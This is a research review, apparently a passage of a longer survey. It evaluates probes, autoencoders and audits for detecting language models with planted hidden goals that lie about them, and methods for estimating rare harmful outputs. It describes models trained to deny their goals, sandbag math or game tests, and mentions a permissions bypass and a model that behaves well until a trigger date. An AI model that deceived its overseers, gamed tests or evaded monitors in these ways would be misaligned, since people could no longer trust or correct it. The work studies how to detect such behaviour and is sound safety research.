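Because the two denials come from different models, the probe might be detecting which model is answering, as other lie detectors have done, instead of whether it is lying. The Bird Labs model allows a better test because it promotes the company only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. For users of the free service, it behaves like the original model, so its denial is true. The probe distinguished the model's denials about Bird Labs from its honest denials of other goals with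 an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it flagged 94% of the Bird Labs denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. The weights are identical in both conditions, so recognizing the model can't explain the difference. But a probe that responded only to lying should have an AUROC of about 0.5 for free users, so the 0.745 suggests that this probe also responds to the subject of the question.

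### Asking the model instead

Asking the model whether it lied is a strong alternative to probing its activations. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This method needs no training data and uses only the model's output probabilities. The table compares it with the axial probe on each model's lies about its own goal and its honest denials of the other models' goals. "Caught" is the share of lies detected at a 2% false-alarm rate.

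| Hidden behavior | AUROC, probe | AUROC, asking | Caught, probe | Caught, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users toward animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
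| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Does badly at math in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The probe and the strongest simple baseline, asking, both had a median AUROC of 0.91. The probe caught a median of 40% of lies, and asking caught 39%. The probe therefore showed no overall advantage, although each method did clearly better on some goals. A forecast that used both might beat either one.

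Asking may work less well on other models. In yes-or-no tests by Cooney and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four hidden behaviors on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Llama's rates are based on its stated answers, though, and its answer probabilities might still rank lies above honest denials.

The probe's worst result was on the model that does badly at math. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the goal when it is only asked about it. When they had it answer a math question first, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but a careful reader could also notice a wrong answer in the transcript, so the second test no longer depends on hidden information. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they conclude that a model wasn't lying whenever a probe fails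 to detect a lie.

These results still improve on earlier probes. On the seven models from Cooney and colleagues, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 against honest answers to control questions, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Part of this 0.19 improvement may come from the fact that this version of the axial probe could read the reasoning, which stated the hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that the new design contributes 0.09 to 0.21, depending on which layer the simpler probe reads. The questions, training data and base models also differed.

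### Planted goals and natural falsehoods

Researchers planted all of these hidden goals. A goal that nobody planted might develop at another stage of training, produce different activations and never appear in the model's reasoning. Cooney and colleagues warn that their trained models probably still resemble models that follow a prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that a dangerous goal might be active only in some situations. For example, an auditor who tested the Bird Labs model only as a free user would find no sign of its hidden goal.

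Political censorship produces falsehoods that interpretability researchers didn't create. Models developed in China gave both true and false answers to 90 sensitive questions. All four probes separated the true answers from the false ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Asking the model worked less well on the Qwen models, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96, but was almost perfect on Kimi K3. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading their visible text, so a reader without access to activations could separate them too. The probes would be useful to someone whose only available readers are censored in the same way, but this test can't show that activations reveal lies that a well-informed reader would miss.

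## Testing tools that explain activations to an investigator

A researcher can score a probe directly because it outputs a number. Other tools output descriptions. For example, a natural-language autoencoder might describe a model as thinking about famous video streamers, and a sparse autoencoder might list 15 features for a single token. Since these descriptions aren't forecasts, a researcher can instead score the forecasts of someone who has read them.

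An investigator estimates the probability of the event twice for the same case, once with the tool and once without. The forecast without the tool is the reference for measuring the tool's incremental skill. If the two forecasts came from different investigators, a useless tool could appear to help because the investigator using it was more careful.

Language models are convenient investigators because the same model can judge a case both with and without the tool, with no memory of the first attempt. Human investigators would remember the case, so a researcher would have to choose at random which cases come with the tool. As a control, the researcher can give the investigator the tool's output for a different case. If that improves the forecasts as much as the real output does, the gain came from extra thinking and not from the activations.

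### Finding behaviors to predict

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on behaviors that nobody planted. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), searches ordinary conversations for odd behavior and edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's response gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses misstated the range. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

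CHIVE works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. The main tests used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are. If a behavior is odd enough and appears in at least 30% of them, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The question then stays fixed.
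3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and a separate model counts how many show the behavior. The agent tries roughly 10 to 15 edits, including some meant to rule out rival explanations.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE keeps only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

Karvonen and colleagues base the labels on the counts alone. They don't treat the explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim is labeled true if the edit changed the measured rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15 points.

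The gap between 15 and 50 points keeps sampling noise out of the labels. If a behavior occurs half the time, an edit with no effect will appear to move the rate by 50 points in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. The gap also removes edits with moderate effects, which are probably the hardest to predict. The false claims still aren't easy, because each describes an edit that the agent thought was worth trying.

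Filters removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or effects that didn't recur. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, 682 of them true. A full run costs about $3,300 in Opus fees, so other developers could afford to repeat the test on a new tool.

### No gain over reading the transcript

The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript, the definition of the behavior, its original rate and a description of the edit. It then gives the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

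- **Activation oracle:** each call asks one question about the activations in a chosen stretch of the transcript.
- **Natural-language autoencoder:** each call returns a description of the activation at up to 32 chosen tokens.
- **Sparse autoencoder:** each call returns the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 chosen tokens.

The tools only read activations. A predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result, and changing the activations would come close to that.

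These are the AUROCs for the claims about Gemma:

| Information used | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and the two autoencoders made Gemini's forecasts much worse. The tools also didn't help Opus with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B.

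Karvonen and colleagues looked for a gain by varying the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. With Opus as the predictor, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The paper doesn't report the limits of those intervals, but it gives an interval of about ±0.02 for another comparison on a test of similar size, so a gain much larger than 0.02 is unlikely. An AI agent also spent a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but found no gain.

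When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, a forecast from the transcript alone had an AUROC of 0.87, which left room for improvement. No tool improved the forecast, even for the 933 claims where it was uncertain, with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

The predictors gave probabilities, but the paper reports only accuracy and AUROC, so we don't know how the tools affected calibration. They may have changed it, because they made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would do nothing. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Overall accuracy fell by about two points on this nearly balanced test. If only one edit in ten had mattered, the same shift would have raised overall accuracy from about 74% to 79%, and the tool would have looked useful without helping Opus tell the two kinds of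 edit apart.

### Why the readings did not help

Each claim links a feature of the prompt to a behavior. The tools' outputs almost always described both, but the transcript usually showed both already. The predictor needed to know whether the feature caused the behavior. An automated judge checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found that they explicitly stated the cause for only three (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcript, instead of only those Opus picked, raised the figure to only 1.2%, so Opus's choice of tokens was not the main problem.

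Weaker clues were common but mostly redundant with the transcript. A second judge, which didn't know which claims were true, found at least one description supporting the link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript forecast raised its AUROC by 0.001.

Some readings did help. Karvonen and colleagues write in a post about the paper that, on the randomNum question, the autoencoder's output described Gemma as probably generating a random integer between min and max. This suggested that the parameter names had misled Gemma.

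In another case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. None of the descriptions mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so Opus correctly inferred that the edit would change nothing and lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25.

Other readings misled Opus. When a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions listed famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had come up with the name on its own. Opus lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change did matter. The Twitch reading increased the squared error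 by 0.27, while the MiniLM reading reduced it by 0.19. A case study that described only the MiniLM reading would make the tool look valuable.

### Training on the same experiments

The experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model then had to predict whether an edit would change what it had just done. Both improved substantially on new claims, including claims from a different source of conversations, and ended within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8.

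The training also improved predictions about sycophancy, which it hadn't targeted. Users described a dispute and gave their own opinion, and the model had to predict whether removing the opinion would change its verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. The larger model always answered no before training. Afterwards it still missed most of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, answering yes in only 11% of them and in none of the others.

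This improvement probably doesn't come from any special access the models have to their own activations. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise matched Llama at predicting Llama's behavior. Both seem to have learned general patterns in how the other model behaves, much as a text forecaster would. The comparison with the three tools is uneven because nobody had trained those tools on this task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training them on it, which would be a good test of whether the activations contain the causal links that the tools failed to report.

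Training the models to explain themselves in their own words was less successful. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described specific edits that often did not matter.

### Searching for planted behaviors

The same kinds of tools have done better on models with planted behaviors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents using the tool beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to narrow training, which often leaves a concept active that appears nowhere in the conversation. If a model has a secret word, an investigator can look for active concepts that the prompt doesn't explain. When a natural behavior has a cause in the prompt, no active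 concept stands out in this way.

Even when researchers plant the behavior, success depends on how the investigator uses the tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that passes only the known tests. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on invented documents describing the behavior. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behavior.

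The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of work, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool. Among the success rates were:

| Tools available | Success rate |
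|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. In each, a helper model writes many varied inputs and returns the target's responses. For example, prefilling makes the target begin its reply with chosen words. Steering toward honesty is a white-box tool that adds a vector to the activations.

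The white-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, which explicitly penalized confessions, the tools averaged three to four percentage points below chat alone. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest models would overestimate how much it helps on harder ones.

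Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but didn't improve the agent's results. They give three reasons:

- **The agent used the tool too little.** It never called the simple text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.
- **The output was distracting.** Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.
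- **The agent didn't see what the evidence meant.** On the model that writes code to pass known tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded by asking generic puzzle and coding questions.

The tools did help in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator uncovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 runs, an activation oracle to 14, and two of the automated black-box tools to 15.

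A more capable agent might use the tools better, since Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model. CHIVE's predictors were stronger and still gained nothing, although their task was different. AuditBench is also a weak test of forecasting skill, because it did not collect probabilities from the agent or penalize wrong guesses. An agent can therefore succeed by listing ten common faults without much confidence in any of them. Asking the agent for the probability that each guess is right would show whether a tool helps it recognize the correct one.

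### Descriptions with one false claim

A false description can also mislead an investigator. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October 2026, tests whether these tools can distinguish a true description of an activation from a nearly identical false one. It studies one released autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

The half of the autoencoder that rebuilds activations from text stood in for a human reader. It turned each candidate description into an activation, and the description whose activation was closer to the original was selected. This stand-in has advantages over a person because it was trained with the half that writes the descriptions and its score uses the real activation.

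In the first test, each of 40 true descriptions was compared with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The true one won all 320 comparisons. In the second, a separate model rewrote the true description to make one claim false, for example by changing a user's interest in trademark compliance to copyright compliance. A judge confirmed that the meaning had changed. The true description won only 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

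The second result covers 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points. Its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the tool may be unable to tell these descriptions apart. If the true rate is about 60%, a test would need about 120 conversations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

The two results can differ so much because the training objective rewards a description for allowing the activation to be rebuilt, and one wrong word barely affects that. The rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees off. On average, a single false claim increased this error by 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The draft also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one autoencoder's training with implausible descriptions. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as the standard version,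 but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

A good reconstruction shows that a description contains information about the activation, but individual details may still be wrong, which could explain some of the misleading readings in CHIVE. A person might do better or worse than the stand-in. The test also assumes that the original descriptions were true, and it covers only claims that anyone could check in the conversation. A reader with only the text might have answered every question correctly, but the draft doesn't include that comparison.

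Claims about a model's plans or intentions are harder to test because the conversation doesn't show whether they are true. The draft proposes creating a known internal state by adding a vector to the activations while leaving the transcript unchanged, so that anyone who reads only the text has to guess the state.

### Explanations that nobody can check

Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Karvonen and colleagues defend this use. They argue that most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, while system cards examine more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, which activations may represent more clearly. They also argue that anyone who can run the model can check CHIVE's answers, whereas the tools' main use is in cases with no ground truth.

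One of the authors made a similar argument in a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. The author considered CHIVE a fair test and thought less of the tools afterward, but had expected them to help most where experiments on the prompt are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from killing someone only because it has noticed that it is in a test. Checking this would require a version of the scenario that the model believes is real, which is very hard to build.

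These are good reasons not to treat CHIVE as conclusive, but they aren't evidence that the tools work on harder cases. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and call the lack of any gain on simple behaviors discouraging.

Another defense of these tools is that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four published case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data. Two older versions of Claude Opus read only a description of each behavior and proposed five causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The check slightly favors the models, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers.

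Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims in system cards as only suggestive when they are based on these tools. A card might report that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Readers will find this reassuring only if they take it to mean that the model wouldn't otherwise have bypassed the permissions, and CHIVE found no sign that the tools help predict what a model would have done otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing these claims by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also suggest separating what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed, since most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool with a transcript reader.

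Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless expects its methods to become more necessary for safety work. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the risk that black-box monitoring will get worse makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. A monitor can be useful without explaining anything if it flags conversations that deserve a closer look, but CHIVE didn't test whether activation monitors can do this.

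Lindsey also wants interpretability to help investigate incidents, and writes that these investigations often depend on what the model was thinking or which features of the context drove its decisions. CHIVE is directly relevant to the second question, because each of its claims is about whether a feature of the prompt drove a behavior. Investigators can use the tools to suggest a cause, but when they can recreate the incident, they should test that cause by editing the prompt.

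## Estimating failures too rare to observe

CHIVE could measure the effect of an edit because each behavior it studied appeared in at least 30% of the model's responses. Some failures matter even at rates far too low to observe by sampling. If n runs of a model show no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, by the same calculation that gave the number of clean cases needed for a strict alarm threshold. Ruling out rates above one in a billion therefore takes about three billion runs without a failure.

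Such low rates can still matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a billion messages would occur two or three times a day, but a test of a million runs would have only a 0.1% chance of showing it. The black-box baseline here is sampling, which means running the model and counting failures. Because sampling works poorly for rare events, information about the model's internals has more room to improve the estimate.

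A second reason to examine a model's internals is that some failures are hard to trigger on purpose. In the recorded talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester with access only to the inputs would have to fake convincing evidence of that date. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles might not work, because an intelligent model could notice that the articles contradict each other. Someone who could read the model's internals might find the check for the date without producing an input that passes it.

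### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024) formally defined the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a distribution of inputs, a model and a yes-or-no property of the model's output, the task is to estimate the probability that a random input leads to an output with that property. The probability is too small to measure by sampling on the available budget.

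Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a model would rank one chosen token, such as "tree", above all others as the next token. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters. The models were small transformers (the usual design for language models) with one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They kept tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method only 65,536 model runs, so plain sampling would usually find no examples of the event.

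These tests use a single token as a stand-in for misbehavior. Wu and Hilton admit that this is unrealistic, since a developer worried about one token could filter it out. The misbehavior that people worry about usually involves a long answer or a series of actions.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains two particular words, and each appears independently in one prompt in 1,000. The failure rate is then one in a million. Importance sampling estimates it in three steps:

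1. Draw prompts from a new distribution in which each word appears half the time. A quarter of these prompts cause the failure.
2. Give each failure a weight equal to its prompt's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Here the weight is (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶.
3. Average the weights over all the prompts, counting prompts without a failure as 0. The expected result is 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

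With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 17% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 33 million prompts to be as precise.

The new distribution has to cover every common way of failing. If some other word also caused failures and the new distribution almost never used it, most estimates would miss those failures. Occasionally a prompt containing that word would be sampled, and its enormous weight would make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the new distribution produces plenty of failures.

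Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose their new distributions. Their first method made each token more likely if it tended to raise the target token's score. The second changed an input one token at a time, favoring changes that raised the score, so it could also find combinations of tokens that work together. Hilton calls both methods black-box but concedes the label is a little arbitrary. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so a tester who can only send prompts couldn't use either method.

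### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton's other approach was to extrapolate from activations. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it computes from the final layer's activation. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activation each time.
2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and vary equally.
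3. Split each activation into two parts. The first lies along the direction of the shortest activation that would put the target token on top, and the second is everything else.
4. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations.
5. Report the share of these that would put the target token on top. A sorting trick avoids checking every pair.

Suppose the target token wins only when both parts are unusually favorable, and each part is favorable in one run in 1,000. Among 65,536 runs, about 66 will have a favorable first part and about 66 a favorable second part, but probably none will have both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 66² successes out of 65,536² pairs, or about one in a million. This is correct if the two parts are independent. Step 2 guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, so they might still take extreme values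 together more or less often than the method assumes.

In the 2024 tests, both importance sampling methods beat QLD. QLD beat a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit and barely improved on a constant guess. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activations because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability.

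### Scoring an estimate of zero

When a method finds no failures, it may estimate their probability as zero, and ordinary scores such as squared error can reward this. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while an estimate of 10⁻⁵ has one of 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The estimate that rules the event out therefore gets the better score. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This loss depends only on the ratio, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero. To avoid infinite losses, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

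Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

L = q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

A higher α increases the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The factor in front keeps the loss from a tenfold error about the same whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The score is proper, so the true probability gets the lowest expected loss.

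Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁶, one estimate is ten times too low and another is ten times too high. Leaving out the tiny shift, the losses are:

| α | Estimate of 10⁻⁷ | Estimate of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared relative error) | 0.405 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 |

At α = 1.5 the two mistakes cost the same, and at α = 2 the underestimate costs almost five times as much.

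Estimates of zero still incur very large losses. With the shift that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 1.5, the loss for an estimate of zero is about 1,065 if the true probability is 10⁻⁶ and about 30 if it is 10⁻⁹. These losses depend heavily on the shift, which is somewhat arbitrary, but the methods' ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the shift over four orders of magnitude.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

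Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new estimator that works on activations. It replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones:

1. Start with 2,000 final-layer activations from random inputs, and measure how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit in each.
2. Set a cutoff that about 40% of the activations pass, record the exact share and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again, then move each copy in many small random steps. Reject any step that would take it below the cutoff, and favor steps toward activations that are typical of the input distribution.
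4. Repeat with higher cutoffs until the target token comes out on top. The estimate is the product of the recorded shares.

If 40% survive each round, 15 rounds are enough to reach a probability of about one in a million (0.4¹⁵ ≈ 1.07 × 10⁻⁶). Step 3 is the weak point because it relies on a fitted formula for how common each activation is. The steps may also lead to activations that no text would produce.

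Parulekar and Liu tested this method on the 2024 benchmark. They fixed a bug in QLD and dropped the adjustment based on true probabilities. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned zero, so QLD became the strongest of the older methods. At α = 1.5, splitting beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model, but at α = 2, QLD did better.

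The ranking flips because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, and a high α penalizes overestimates lightly. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token. On hexadecimal strings with the two-layer model, splitting's loss at α = 1.5 was 273, compared with 66 for QLD.

But QLD isn't necessarily the better choice for someone who fears underestimates. Multiplying all of splitting's estimates by a constant might also lower its loss at α = 2, and a researcher could choose the constant using events common enough to count. The benchmark's "true" probabilities are also noisy for the rarest events. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its "true" probability has a standard error of almost half its value.

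### Rare responses to ordinary prompts

More recent methods estimate how often a model's full response to a fixed prompt will be harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request.

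Some of those answers may be labeling mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. They added a vector to the model's activations that made refusals less likely, sampled from this altered model, and weighted each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it also worked for sycophancy and hallucination rates. This result doesn't show that activations are necessary, because a model fine-tuned or prompted to misbehave could also supply the harmful responses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead repeatedly edits a response and accepts or rejects each edit.

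Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, does not require an altered model. It generates many responses in parallel, each starting with the same weight, and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished responses into groups. It then copies or discards responses until every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. Rare kinds of openings that could lead to harmful responses therefore get more continuations without gaining total weight. The combined weight of the harmful responses at the end is an unbiased estimate of their probability, regardless of how the method groups responses.

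The grouping does affect how many samples the method needs. In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ chance of turning a children's story toxic. The gain in the table is the number of plain samples that one weighted ensemble sample is worth:

| Grouping based on | Gain |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score of the story so far | 0.38 |
| Activations at first, then the toxicity score | 1.01 to 2.16 |

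The range in the last row comes from three ways of reading the activations. The comparison is useful because it changes only the signal and keeps the sampling method the same. The toxicity score of a harmless opening is little help in predicting how the story will end, while the activations apparently contain some information about where it is going. However, the score comes from a classifier that rates the toxicity of the text so far, so a text model trained to predict toxic endings from harmless openings would be a stronger baseline. Liu and colleagues suggest using an outside text model to form the groups but leave this to future work.

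Liu and colleagues also report that their best estimates came within 1% to 4% of the reference probability. This is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the reference is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples and so has a standard error of about 28%.

They then tested the method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per estimate. In the three categories they highlight, the average estimate was closest to the reference when they grouped by activations first. But harmful answers weren't very rare here, with rates from 0.25% to 3.8%. Across five runs, the estimates for the two higher rates varied about as much as plain sampling's would, or slightly more, while those for the lowest rate varied less than half as much as plain sampling's would. This fits the idea that the method helps most with rare events, although five runs are too few to be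 sure.

Researchers can also reuse the method's samples to estimate the rate under a broader definition of harm, because the samples come from the original model. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story, the importance sampling methods underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while weighted ensemble sampling with activations was off by 1% to 2%.

### Estimates without sampling

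Wu and Hilton's work came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wants to estimate rare failures from a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. This estimate is only valid if the conditions really are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

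ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is about estimating a network's average output. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of a catastrophe. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the average at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples, though ARC has no formal definition of the term.

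In ARC's first version of the principle, the explanation could have just stated the answer. The current version prevents this by requiring the algorithm to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version requires a way to build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. No person would need to understand the explanation, which sets this work apart from most interpretability research.

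ARC expects such estimates merely to match sampling in the worst case but to beat it easily on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. So far the clearest success is on networks with no learned structure at all. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks of fully connected layers, with random weights and normally distributed random inputs. (This is a different Wu from the one in the 2024 paper.)

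Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For example, if a neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, and the values it receives are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. The algorithm tracks means, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more of them takes more computation but gives a more accurate result if the network is wide enough.

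Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width when high accuracy is required. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used standard ones. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four.

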